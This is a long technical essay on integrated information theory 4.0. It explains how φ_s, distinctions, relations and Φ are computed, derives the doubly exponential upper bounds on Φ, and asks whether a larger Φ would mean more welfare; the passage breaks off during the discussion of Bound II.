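# How distinctions and relations multiply in IIT 4.0, and whether a larger Φ means more welfare

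## How IIT 4.0 assigns the number Φ to a network

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has developed with colleagues since the early 2000s. Tononi starts from experience, whereas most scientific work on consciousness starts from the brain and asks which of its processes give rise to experience. He lists what he takes to be true of every possible experience, then asks what a physical system would have to be like to have one. His answer concerns causes and effects among the system's parts, which one can in principle write as probabilities and use in a calculation. For a network in a given state, the calculation yields a structure, which IIT identifies with how the experience feels, and a number, Φ (capital phi), which IIT identifies with how much consciousness there is.

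*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory in full. In this version, Φ is a sum, and the number of terms can grow far faster than the network does. If more consciousness meant more welfare, a modest difference in size between two minds could then become an enormous difference in how much welfare is at stake for them. Whether that follows depends on what the sum counts.

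More than 100 academics have called IIT pseudoscience. In *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that IIT's core claims are untestable "even in principle", while Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the charge of pseudoscience and looked for lessons in the dispute. In April, the Cogitate consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), which reported results that challenge both IIT and its rival, global neuronal workspace theory. The experiments tested predictions about brain activity but not Φ, which nobody can compute for a brain.

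### From experience to causes and effects

IIT starts from five axioms, properties that its proponents hold to be true of every conceivable experience. They turn each axiom into a postulate, a requirement on a set of physical units.

| Property of every experience | Requirement on the units | Where it enters the calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | They have causes and effects within their own set | Everything outside the set becomes fixed background |
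| Information: it is this specific one | Their present state points to one particular past state and one next state | Intrinsic information |
| Integration: it is a whole | They do this jointly, beyond what separate parts would do | φ_s |
| Exclusion: it has definite borders | One definite set, at one level of detail | The set with the highest φ_s |
| Composition: it has a structure | Subsets have causes and effects of their own, and these overlap | Distinctions, relations and Φ |

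The step from the left column to the middle one is what Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation", not a deduction, so a critic can accept all five properties and still reject the translation.

In IIT 4.0, a unit is anything with a small number of states (usually two, ON and OFF) that an observer could set and then watch. The calculation of Φ starts from a table of transition probabilities, which gives the probability of each next state of the network for each present state. A network of six on–off units has 64 states, so its table has 64 rows and 64 columns. The rows cover every state an experimenter could put the network into, including states it would never enter when left alone, and the calculation weights them all equally as the baseline of chance. Voltages, materials and the meaning of any signal affect Φ only through the probabilities in the table.

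### Finding the complex

Before adding anything up, IIT has to identify which units belong together. It does this with system integrated information, φ_s (small phi), which measures how much a set of units resists being cut into parts. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives the steps for calculating it.

The calculation first looks for the next state that the set's present state most strongly brings about. For each candidate it multiplies two factors:

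intrinsic effect information = p(next | present) × log₂ [ p(next | present) / p(next) ]

Here p(next) is the probability of that next state averaged over all present states. The logarithm is the informativeness, which measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. The factor in front is the selectivity, which measures how concentrated the probability is on that one state. The candidate with the highest product is the set's effect state. A parallel calculation finds its cause state, using as the selectivity the probability, by Bayes' rule, that this past state led to the present one. The products are measured in "ibits", which are bits weighted by a probability.

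The selectivity factor makes the measure fall sharply with noise. Marshall and colleagues computed it for four deterministic units, each with a different input–output rule. One of 16 possible next states is certain, so the value is 1 × log₂ 16 = 4 ibits. When they made a single unit go to its expected state with probability only 0.6, the value fell to 1.95. The logarithm alone would have fallen only to about 3.3. Redundancy also lowers the measure. When they gave one of the four units the same rule as another, two different past states could have led to the present one, and the cause value dropped to 1.5.

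Next comes the cutting. A partition divides the set into two or more parts and severs the inputs of a part, its outputs, or both, replacing each severed connection with random noise. The value of φ for that partition has the same form as before, with the probability after the cut in place of the chance probability:

φ_e = p(effect state | present) × log₂ [ p(effect state | present) / p_cut(effect state | present) ]

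Some partitions disrupt a set more than others, so the calculation looks for the set's weakest point. It divides each partition's φ by the number of possible connections the partition severs, picks the partition with the lowest result, and reports that partition's undivided φ. The smaller of the cause and effect values is φ_s. Both minimising steps rest on IIT's principle of minimal existence: "nothing exists more than the least it exists". A network in which signals run only forward gets zero, because cutting the missing return path changes nothing.

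For example, Albantakis and colleagues analysed a ring of six units, each of which copies the one before it with a little noise. Under their formula, each copy is correct with probability 0.982, so the whole expected next state has probability 0.982⁶, or about 0.897. The weakest partition splits the ring into two arcs of three units and severs the two links between them. (Severing only one link ties with this after the division, and the rule for ties takes the partition with the larger value before the division.) Each of the two units that lose their input now reaches its expected state with probability 0.5. The logarithm is therefore 2 × log₂(0.982 / 0.5), or about 1.95. Multiplying this by 0.897 gives about 1.75, which agrees with the published φ_s of 1.74 up to rounding.

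Many overlapping sets of units in the same network can have a φ_s above zero. In IIT, a complex is a set whose φ_s is higher than that of every other set that shares units with it, and only complexes are conscious. In a three-unit example from the same paper, units A and B together have a φ_s of 0.17, all three units have 0.13, and A alone has 0.04. So A and B form the complex, and the third unit is part of their background. The search is then repeated among the remaining units until the network is divided into complexes that do not overlap.

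### What N counts

The search covers levels of detail as well as borders. A group of small units can count as one larger "macro" unit, with a few states of its own and slower updates, if the group is more integrated than anything one could build from its constituents. The right level, or grain, is the one that gives the complex the highest φ_s.

So N, which all the later growth formulas depend on, is the number of units in the complex at that grain. Counting neurons or transistors instead is an easy mistake, and it makes the formulas give wildly wrong answers. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, describe a hypothetical case in which the units of the human complex are minicolumns, narrow vertical groups of cortical neurons, that update about every 30 milliseconds. N would then be the number of minicolumns in the complex. A single neuron could change its firing rate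 without changing the experience, as long as its minicolumn stayed in the same macro state.

Parts outside the complex also do not count towards N, however many there are. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but Tononi and Boly describe its small zones as largely independent of one another and infer that it cannot form a large complex. They predict that the human complex lies mainly in the back of the cortex, but call this prediction controversial. Nobody has established the complex's grain either, so any figure for a person's N is for now an assumption.

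### Distinctions, relations and the sum

Once the complex is identified, the procedure treats each of its non-empty subsets, in its current state, as a possible mechanism, meaning something that has causes and effects of its own within the complex. A complex of N units has 2^N − 1 such subsets, ranging from single units to the whole complex.

For each mechanism the procedure tries out every possible purview, meaning a set of units whose past or next state the mechanism might constrain. It averages over all states of the units outside the mechanism, so that their influence does not leak in. It then finds the purview state that the mechanism most favours, looks for the weakest partition of the connections between mechanism and purview, and computes a φ of the same form as above:

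φ_e(mechanism, purview) = selectivity × informativeness = π(z | m) × log₂ [ π(z | m) / π_cut(z | m) ]

Here m is the present state of the mechanism, z is the favoured state of the purview, and π is the probability after averaging. If the logarithm is negative, the value is zero. The purview with the highest φ is the mechanism's effect, and the same search among past states gives its cause. φ_d is the smaller of the cause's and effect's φ values. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) point out in *Upper bounds for integrated information* that adding units to a purview can never raise the selectivity, so a larger purview has the highest φ only if it adds enough informativeness.

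A distinction is a mechanism with a φ_d above zero, together with its cause and effect, provided that these agree with the cause state and effect state of the complex as a whole. IIT 4.0 requires this agreement on the ground that an experience can only be the one specific experience it is.

A pair of units can have an effect that neither member has alone. For example, if A and B are both ON and a third unit switches ON only when both are, the third unit is certain to switch ON. Cutting the link from either A or B lowers that probability to one half. In the copying ring, each unit takes input from just one other, so a pair has only the two separate effects of its members. The ring's distinctions are therefore the six single units, each with a φ_d of 0.982 × log₂(0.982 / 0.5), or about 0.956.

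When the causes or effects of different distinctions overlap over the same units in the same states, the overlap is a relation. Each relation has a strength, φ_r, which derives from the φ_d values of the distinctions it joins and never exceeds the smallest of them. Any subset of the distinctions may form a relation, so there are roughly 2 to the power 2^N possible relations.

Φ is the sum of the φ_d values of all distinctions and the φ_r values of all relations. For the ring, Albantakis and colleagues report a Φ of 7.65 ibits, of which about 5.74 comes from the six distinctions and the other 1.91 from relations. The relations' share is unusually small because a ring has so few overlaps.

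Distinctions and relations together make up the Φ-structure, which IIT identifies with the quality of the experience. The structure's total, Φ, is the "quantity of consciousness", which Tononi and his coauthors mean as a claim about existence. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe it as "how much an entity exists intrinsically (for itself)", and Tononi and Boly as "the degree of intrinsic existence". None of these phrases refers to intensity, pleasure or pain.

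The evidence for the identification is thin, and most of it concerns whether someone is conscious at all. Albantakis and colleagues predict that Φ is high in waking and dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. Researchers have tested this by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the response is. Tononi and Boly report that the resulting index is high whenever people are conscious and low when they are not, which is an impressive result for a clinical tool. But Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe such measures as crude proxies for φ_s. The results also don't show whether an experience with twice the Φ is twice as much of anything.

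### Where φ_s and Φ come apart

A network with a high φ_s need not have a high Φ. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a network of five units, densely connected by excitatory and inhibitory links, with a φ_s of 1.1 and a Φ of 22.26. The copying ring has more units and a higher φ_s, 1.74, but its Φ is only about a third as large.

They also built three networks of three on–off units with identical input-output behavior. Each counts eight coins before opening a tollbooth gate. Two of them have a φ_s of 2 ibits but Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64. The third has a φ_s of zero because one of its units affects the other two but receives nothing back, so the network splits into three tiny complexes.

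IIT 4.0 first uses φ_s to identify which set of units is conscious, then adds up Φ for that set. A larger set with a rich internal structure contributes no Φ of its own if some part of it has even a slightly higher φ_s. In another published example, four units with a φ_s of 0.27 form the complex and exclude the full network of six, whose φ_s is 0.15.

Φ can therefore jump when the wiring barely changes. Tononi and Boly give the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They predict that if its transmission were gradually weakened, a single consciousness would at some point suddenly become two, and two smaller values would replace the Φ of the whole. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use Φ to measure how much is at stake, because Φ depends on which sets of units win a comparison that does not use Φ.

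The definition of φ_s has also changed since 2023. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a fully deterministic system has no alternatives from its own point of view. An experimenter can set a unit that copies its own state to ON or OFF, but a unit left alone in the ON state can only stay ON, so from its own point of view there is no difference to make. They therefore add a term, intrinsic differentiation, which on the effect side is −log₂ p(effect state | present), and cap φ_s at the lowest of the old values and this new one. When the next state is certain, the term is zero, and so is φ_s.

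Under the new rule, all three coin counters have a φ_s of zero because they are deterministic, so none of them is a complex. The copying ring keeps a nonzero φ_s because it is noisy, but that value can be no higher than −log₂ 0.897, about 0.16, which is less than a tenth of the published figure. Tononi and Boly's overview already includes the new term. Results about deterministic networks in the IIT 4.0 literature hold for the 2023 definition, but under the 2025 definition such networks need at least a little noise to have any consciousness by the theory's measure.

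These examples have at most six units. A full analysis must check every candidate set, every way of cutting it, and every mechanism with every purview, then repeat this at every grain. Albantakis and colleagues accept that this is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units.

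## Networks of two to six units: counting distinctions and relations

Φ can grow so fast because IIT 4.0 builds distinctions from subsets of units, and relations from sets of distinctions. N units give at most 2^N − 1 distinctions, one for each non-empty subset. Any non-empty set of distinctions may form a relation, so Zaeemzadeh and Tononi put the maximum number of relations at 2^(2^N − 1) − 1.

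| Units (N) | Most distinctions possible | Most relations possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |

Each extra unit roughly doubles the number of possible distinctions. The number of possible relations roughly squares and then doubles again.

These counts are upper limits, and a real network can fall far below them. Many subsets of units have no irreducible cause and effect, and many sets of distinctions have no unit in common. Φ is the sum of the strengths of the distinctions and relations, so a million very weak relations can contribute less than ten strong ones.

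### The strength of a relation

The first step in calculating φ_r is to list every unit in each distinction's cause or effect. This list is the distinction's combined purview. A unit that appears in both the cause and the effect counts once if its state is the same in each, and twice if the states are opposite. Albantakis and colleagues assume that a distinction's φ_d is spread evenly over this list, so a distinction with a φ_d of 0.6 and a combined purview of three units has 0.2 per unit.

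For a relation among two or more distinctions:

φ_r = (number of units that all the combined purviews share) × (smallest φ_d ÷ size of combined purview among the distinctions)

The minimum comes from the principle of minimal existence, which also governs φ_s. Detaching any one distinction destroys the relation, so the distinction with the lowest φ_d per unit limits the relation's strength. That distinction can have a high total φ_d if it is spread over many units.

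A single distinction can also form a relation with itself, if its cause and its effect overlap. The formula above would be useless for this case, because a distinction trivially shares its whole combined purview with itself. The rule for self-relations therefore counts only the units that appear in both the cause and the effect, in the same state:

φ_r of a self-relation = (number of units in both cause and effect) × (φ_d ÷ size of combined purview)

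Two distinctions can overlap in several ways at once. The cause of one may overlap with the cause of the other, with its effect, or with both. Albantakis and colleagues call each such combination a face of the relation, and a relation among h ≥ 2 distinctions can have up to 3^h faces. Faces help describe the kind of relation, but each set of distinctions contributes only one φ_r to Φ, however many faces the relation has.

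### A worked example with two units

This example has two units, A and B, and its values are invented to show the arithmetic, not calculated from a table of transition probabilities. All three possible mechanisms are irreducible, with a φ_d of 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 2 for the pair AB. Every cause and every effect covers both units, always in the same states. Each combined purview therefore has two units, and φ_d per unit is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for AB.

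| Distinctions in the relation | Shared units | Smallest φ_d per unit | φ_r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with itself | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B with itself | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AB with itself | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and AB | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and AB | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B and AB | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The distinctions add up to 4, the self-relations to 4 and the other relations to 4, so Φ is 12. Without the distinction AB, only A, B, their self-relations and the relation between them would remain, and Φ would be 5.

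Nobody could list relations this way for a large network. Albantakis and colleagues prove a shortcut that needs only the list of distinctions. For each unit in a given state, take the k distinctions whose combined purviews include it and sort them by φ_d per unit, smallest first. Then:

sum of φ_r, leaving out self-relations = Σ over units, Σ from i = 1 to k, of (i-th smallest φ_d per unit) × (2^(k−i) − 1)

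Each distinction's weight is the number of sets whose value it determines. The weakest of the k distinctions determines the value of every set that contains it and at least one other, and there are 2^(k−1) − 1 of those. The second weakest determines the value of the 2^(k−2) − 1 sets that contain it and at least one other but not the weakest, and so on up to the strongest, which has a weight of zero. A relation over two units is counted once for each of them, which accounts for the "number of shared units" in the original formula.

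In the example, k is 3 for both units, and the sorted values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with weights 3, 1 and 0. Each unit therefore contributes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the two units together contribute 4, as in the table.

The weights also show which distinctions affect Φ most. If one could add 2 ibits of φ_d to this network, putting both into AB would raise Φ from 12 to 16, while putting one each into A and B would raise it to 20. With 20 distinctions on the same unit, the weakest would have a weight of 524,287 and the strongest still a weight of zero.

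### The published networks

Albantakis and colleagues analysed networks of three to six units. Where the paper's text doesn't give the number of relations, the table shows the upper limit that follows from the number of distinctions, marked "at most".

| Network | Units in the complex | Distinctions | Relations | Φ in ibits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin counter, first design | 3 | 6 of 7 | at most 63 | 21.01 |
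| Coin counter, second design | 3 | fewer than 6 | at most 31 | 3.64 |
| Five-unit network with one unit disabled | 4 | 14 of 15 | at most 16,383 | 3.35 |
| Five-unit network | 5 | 23 of 31 | 13,740 | 22.26 |
| Copying ring | 6 | 6 of 63 | 4 | 7.65 |
| Specialised lattice | 6 | 27 of 63 | over 1.5 million | 11,452 |

The formula gives four relations for the copying ring, which can be checked against the published Φ. Each unit's cause is the unit before it and its effect is the unit after it, so each combined purview has two units and φ_d per unit is 0.956 / 2, or 0.478. Every unit therefore appears in two distinctions, once as the effect of the unit before it and once as the cause of the unit after it. These two distinctions specify the same state for the unit only if its neighbours are in the same state as each other. In the published example, one unit is ON and the other five are OFF, so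 the two units next to the ON unit have neighbours in different states and no relation forms over them. Each of the other four units carries one relation of 0.478, and these add up to the 1.91 ibits that relations contribute to the ring's Φ.

The specialised lattice has the same number of units as the ring, in the same states, but about 1,500 times as much Φ. Its units follow different input–output rules, and their inputs and outputs partly overlap, so many groups of units have effects that their members lack separately. The lattice therefore has 27 distinctions, while the ring has six. Because those 27 overlap heavily, they form over 1.5 million relations, which is only around 1% of the 134 million sets one can make from them.

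Wiring can also keep the count low by breaking a network up. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a network of six units in three strongly linked pairs, with weak links between the pairs. It splits into three complexes, each with two or three distinctions and at most five relations. In another network, all signals pass through one central unit. Too many different past and next states are compatible with the present one, and the largest complex has only two units.

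More relations do not always mean a higher Φ. The first coin counter has at most 63 relations and the five-unit network has 13,740, but their Φ values are nearly the same. The average distinction or relation has a strength of at least 0.3 ibits in the coin counter and about 0.0016 in the five-unit network, partly because the coin counter is deterministic and the five-unit network is noisy. The minimum in the formula lowers the five-unit network's average further, since a large set of distinctions is likely to include a weak one. Determinism also helps explain why the four-unit complex in the table has a Φ of 3.35, while *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a Φ of 391.25 for a deterministic four-unit network. Like the coin counters, that network would not be a complex under the 2025 definition of φ_s.

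The four-unit complex comes from an experiment on the five-unit network. Albantakis and colleagues first switched one unit from ON to OFF, leaving it able to switch back. The number of distinctions stayed at 23, and Φ fell somewhat because fewer of them overlapped. They then fixed the unit at OFF, so it could no longer make any difference. The complex shrank to the other four units and Φ fell to 3.35, less than a sixth of its original value.

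These results are sensitive to the details of the calculation. In the paper's preprint of January 2023, Albantakis and colleagues reported 21 distinctions, 4,760 relations and a Φ of 10.79 for the five-unit network. The published version reports two more distinctions, nearly three times as many relations and about twice the Φ. Switching the one unit OFF raised Φ in the preprint but lowers it in the published version. The lattice's Φ rose from 6,747 to 11,452 between the two versions, with only three more distinctions. I would not put much weight on any single Φ value in this literature.

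Ties are another source of variation. Two candidate causes or effects of a mechanism sometimes have exactly the same φ, and Mayeux (2026) points out in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* that Φ can depend on which one the calculation uses. The preprint's rule is to choose the one that makes Φ largest, which is generally the one that forms the most relations. The rule tends to favour larger purviews.

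### Should every set of distinctions count?

In the two-unit example, the three pairs of distinctions contribute 3 ibits, and the triple contributes 1 more even though it covers the same two units as each pair. In a larger network, if ten distinctions all include the same unit in the same state, they form 45 pairs but 1,013 sets of two or more, and Φ has a term for every set. An eleventh distinction that includes the unit in that state raises the number of sets to 2,036.

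Albantakis and colleagues justify relations by the structure of experience. Someone lying in bed experiences a body on a bed and a bed in a room, which is more than a list of three things. To account for the whole experience, the structure of causes and effects must include something that corresponds to how these things fit together. They argue that a larger mechanism can't provide this, because a mechanism has a cause and an effect of its own, whereas a relation concerns how the causes and effects of several mechanisms overlap.

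Their illustration uses three units, a, b and c. If a system's mechanisms have effects on a, on b, on c, and on all three together, there are three relations, and nothing puts the units in order. Adding effects on ab and on bc, but not on ac, brings the total to 17 relations: ten between two effects, six among three and one among four. The relation among four effects is over b, the middle unit in the sequence. Albantakis and colleagues hold that the pattern of overlaps orders the units from a to c.

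A decent argument for including triples in the structure is that the strengths of the pairs don't always show whether there is a triple. For example, any two of the purviews ab, bc and ac share one unit, but no unit belongs to all three. Any two of the purviews ab, ac and ad also share one unit, but it is always a, which belongs to all three. If every distinction has the same φ_d, the pairwise relations have the same strengths in both cases, but only the second case has a triple.

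But someone who knows which units each pair shares can work out the triple. The proof of the shortcut also shows that the number of relations and the sum of their strengths follow from the list of distinctions alone. A critic could therefore object that the relations are redundant. When ten distinctions share one unit, for example, that fact alone implies all 1,013 relations. If the relations contain nothing that was not already in the distinctions, adding them to Φ seems to count the same thing many times.

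A defender of IIT can reply that the same reasoning would also exclude the distinctions, since they follow from the transition probabilities and the present state, and that would leave nothing to add up in Φ. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi stress that Φ differs fundamentally from Shannon information, the standard measure of information in communication, which cannot exceed N bits for N on–off units. On their view, Φ measures how much exists from the system's own perspective, not how much an observer would need to be told, and a relation can exist even if an observer could have predicted it.

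I think the reply answers the claim that relations are unreal because one can derive them, but it is a weaker defense of how IIT adds them up. In IIT, a pair of units counts only for what its members don't do separately, but the formula for φ_r has no such step. It measures how much would be lost by detaching a distinction from the set, without subtracting what the smaller relations within the set already account for. In the two-unit example, the triple gets 1 ibit, the same as each of the pairs inside it. A defender could say that detaching any member destroys the triple, so it is irreducible in its own right. That would explain why the triple gets its own term, but it leaves open why the term should be as large as if the pairs weren't there.

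If Φ included only distinctions, self-relations and pairs, six units could give at most 63 distinctions and 2,016 relations instead of 9.2 × 10^18. The number of terms would then grow exponentially with N rather than doubly exponentially.

The doubly exponential count of relations is a fairly recent addition to IIT. Earlier versions did not count relations at all, and in IIT 3.0 the quantity of consciousness depended only on the distinctions that the weakest partition of the system affected. According to the preprint, Haun and Tononi's 2019 paper *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* gave the first explicit account of relations. IIT 4.0 then replaced that paper's method of measuring the strength of relations.

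One could also keep the relations without summing them into Φ. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, propose replacing Φ with several quantities that would describe a state of consciousness along different dimensions. They don't make the redundancy objection, but on their approach a triple overlap could help determine what an experience is like without adding to a single score for how much consciousness there is.

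## The upper bound for n units and networks built to approach it

Φ depends on how strong each distinction and relation is, so counting the possible ones is not enough to bound it. If a distinction's strength, φ_d, had no limit, a single distinction could make Φ arbitrarily large. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that φ_d is bounded and use this to derive an upper bound on Φ. For N on–off units, this bound depends only on N and holds for any wiring, transition probabilities and present state. It grows doubly exponentially with N and already exceeds 10^20 for six units.

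### Why a connection is worth at most one bit

Suppose a mechanism makes it likely that some unit C will be OFF at the next step. The procedure calculates this probability by holding the mechanism's units in their present state and averaging over all states of the other units. If the connection from a mechanism unit A to C is cut, A is no longer held in its state, and the average runs over twice as many states, including all the old ones. In the worst case, the new states never lead to C being OFF, and the average halves. Halving a probability lowers its logarithm by exactly one bit, so cutting one connection can lower it by at most one bit.

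The losses for different purview units add up. IIT assumes that the units' next states are independent of one another once the present state of the network is fixed, so their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. A partition that severs ten connections therefore costs at most ten bits. There are |M| × |Z| possible connections between a mechanism of |M| units and a purview of |Z| units, and the selectivity factor, being a probability, can only lower the result. This gives:

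φ_d ≤ |M| × |Z|

In a network of six units, for example, a mechanism of three units can have a φ_d of at most 18 ibits. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show in their appendix that the limit stays the same under some other measures of the difference between two probabilities, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is standard in information theory.

φ_s has a similar limit. Marshall and colleagues proved that the φ_s of a partition cannot exceed the number of possible connections it severs, which for a network of two or more units is never more than N(N − 1). That is 30 for six units and 90 for ten. So φ_s grows at most with the square of N, while Φ has a doubly exponential ceiling.

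### The ceiling on Φ

No purview has more than N units, so a mechanism of |M| units contributes at most |M| × N to the sum of φ_d. The average subset contains half of the units, and there are 2^N subsets, so:

sum of φ_d ≤ (N² / 2) × 2^N

For the relations, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi start from the shortcut that calculates their total strength from the list of distinctions. Take one unit in a given state that belongs to the combined purviews of k distinctions, and let S be the total of their φ_d per unit. Because the weakest distinction has the largest weight, the relations over this unit are strongest, for a fixed S, when all k distinctions have the same φ_d per unit. They then contribute:

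S × [ (2^k − 1) / k − 1 ]

This expression rises with k, and k can be no larger than the number of possible distinctions, K = 2^N − 1. Each distinction spreads its φ_d evenly over its combined purview, so adding up S over all units and states gives the sum of φ_d again. Self-relations can add at most the same sum once more. Putting these together gives:

Φ ≤ (N² / 2) × 2^N × [ 1 + (2^K − 1) / K ], where K = 2^N − 1

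The upper bounds in the table were calculated from these formulas, not reported by Zaeemzadeh and Tononi. The last column gives the highest Φ among the networks of each size in the previous section.

| Units (N) | Ceiling on the sum of φ_d | Ceiling on Φ | Highest Φ above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | about 27 | none |
| 3 | 36 | about 689 | 21.01 |
| 4 | 128 | about 2.8 × 10^5 | 391.25 |
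| 5 | 400 | about 2.8 × 10^10 | 22.26 |
| 6 | 1,152 | about 1.7 × 10^20 | 11,452 |

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's published inequality is looser and gives about twice these values for all but the smallest networks. It limits S separately for each unit in each state, without using the fact that these totals add up to the sum of φ_d. Both versions grow at the same rate, N² × 2^(2^N). Mayeux reports a formal verification of that rate in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. For ten units, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10^309.

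When the upper bound on Φ is large, distinctions contribute only a tiny part of it. With six units, they can contribute at most 1,152 of the 1.7 × 10^20 ibits, and relations among them contribute the rest.

The small networks from the previous section have Φ far below the upper bounds for their sizes. The three-unit coin counter has about 3% of its bound, and the six-unit lattice is below its bound by a factor of more than 10^16. The bound shows that Φ is finite for a given number of on–off units, but it is so far above the known cases that it is a poor estimate of any particular network's Φ.

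### The ceiling in IIT 3.0

In the previous version of the theory, the ceiling was far lower. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, proved a bound for IIT 3.0, which measured differences between probability distributions by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For n on–off units, a single mechanism's φ could be at most n/2, and the whole network's Φ was limited to:

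Φ ≤ (2^n − 1) × 3n² / 4

The first factor is the number of possible mechanisms. Without a term for relations, the bound is a single exponential multiplied by a square. It is 1,701 for six units and 76,725 for ten.

IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 measure Φ differently, so the absolute values are not directly comparable, but the growth rates are. Going from six units to seven multiplies the upper bound by 2.7 in IIT 3.0 and by about 2.5 × 10^19 in IIT 4.0. Anyone who had based a theory of moral weight on Φ in 2016 would have had to revise it drastically in 2023, even though the networks had not changed.

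### Units with more than two states

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove their results for on–off units and remark that they extend to units with more states. The extension is short. If A has k possible states, cutting its connection to C makes the average run over k times as many states instead of twice as many. The probability can then fall to 1/k of its old value, and the connection is worth up to log₂ k bits. The number of subsets of units does not change, and neither does the number of possible relations. If every unit has k states, the whole ceiling is therefore multiplied by log₂ k:

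φ_d ≤ |M| × |Z| × log₂ k

ceiling on Φ for k states = log₂ k × ceiling on Φ for two states

So N does not bound Φ unless the number of states has a limit too. For example, two units could each have k states, with both going to state 0 only if both are already in state 0. When both are in state 0, each of the four connections contributes the full log₂ k bits, and the pair has a φ_d of 4 × log₂ k, which grows without limit as k does.

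However, the upper bound grows very slowly with the number of states per unit. It is only ten times as high for units with 1,024 states as for on–off units. Six units would each need about 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10^19 states to raise the bound as much as adding a seventh on–off unit would.

The upper bound depends heavily on the choice of units. Six units with four states each have 4,096 possible joint states, and so do twelve on–off units. Yet the upper bound is about 3.4 × 10^20 for the first network and a number with more than 1,200 digits for the second. Nobody knows the right grain for describing a brain, so an estimate of its maximum Φ could be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude just because someone described pairs of on–off units as single units with four states.

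### Why distinctions cannot all reach their maximum

A distinction reaches φ_d = |M| × |Z| only if its mechanism determines the purview with certainty and every connection contributes a full bit. One mechanism can meet both conditions, but this prevents other mechanisms from meeting them.

In the earlier example, unit C switches ON only when A and B are both ON, as they are now. Cutting both connections lowers the probability of C switching ON from 1 to one quarter, so the pair's φ for its effect on C is 2 ibits, the maximum for two units and one purview unit. Cutting only one connection gives a smaller φ, but the two cuts tie once each φ is divided by the number of connections cut, and in a tie the larger φ counts. A alone raises the probability only from one quarter to one half, so its φ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 ibits, half the maximum for a single unit.

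If C instead copies A, A alone determines C, and A's φ is the full 1 ibit. But the pair AB now has a φ of zero, because cutting the connection from B to C changes nothing.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove this in general. If a mechanism reaches its maximum over a purview, no subset or superset of that mechanism can reach its own maximum over any purview that shares a unit with the first. For example, if a mechanism of two units fixes C's next state, that state follows at least a quarter of all the network's states. A mechanism of three units could reach its maximum only if the same state followed no more than an eighth of them, so the two mechanisms cannot both reach their maximum over purviews that include C.

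Therefore, in any network of more than one unit, at least some distinctions fall short of their maximum φ, so the network can't reach the upper bound in the table. For example, if every unit copies only itself, each unit has the maximum φ for a single unit, but every larger mechanism has a φ of zero.

Mechanisms of the same size also compete if they share units. Suppose that A, B and C are all OFF, and that each pair of units has to guarantee that its own two units will stay OFF. A must then stay OFF whenever A and either B or C are OFF. If A loses its connection from B, C may still be OFF and keep A OFF, so A stays OFF with probability 3/4. The same is true of B if it loses its connection from A. The weakest partition of the pair AB severs these two connections, a loss of 2 × log₂(4/3), or about 0.83 ibits, compared with a maximum of 4 for two units over themselves.

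With four units instead of three, the same calculation gives only 0.39 ibits, because two other units could now stand in for the missing one. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that whenever all mechanisms of a given size guarantee their own next state, none of them can reach its maximum. The only exceptions are mechanisms of one unit, which don't overlap, and the mechanism that contains the whole network, which is the only one of its size.

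### Bounds I to III

To see how much these conflicts lower the ceiling, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi compare three bounds, each based on a different assumption about the mechanisms.

| Bound | What it assumes about every mechanism | Sum of φ_d | Growth of the sum of φ_r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | φ_d = \|M\| × N; its cause and effect cover the whole network | (N² / 2) × 2^N | N² × 2^(2^N) |
| II | φ_d = \|M\|²; its cause and effect cover only its own units | (N(N + 1) / 4) × 2^N | N² × 2^(2^(N − 1)) |
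| III | It guarantees its own next state, with the φ left over after competition; its cause covers the whole network | close to 2^N | 2^(2^N) |

Bound I uses the same limit on φ_d as the ceiling in the earlier table, but caps each mechanism at its own maximum. Single units can have at most N ibits each, and they limit the strength of most relations, so Bound I is somewhat lower than that ceiling. Adding up the distinctions, self-relations and other relations gives a maximum Φ of 465 for three units and about 5.6 × 10^19 for six, again calculated from the paper's formulas. No network reaches Bound I either.

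Bound II describes networks in which no two mechanisms have the same purview. Haun and Tononi used such a structure to explain why experienced space feels extended. Each unit belongs to the purviews of only about half of the mechanisms. In a network of six units, that means 32 distinctions for each unit instead of 63, and about 4.3 × 10^9 sets of distinctions instead of 9.2 × 10^18.

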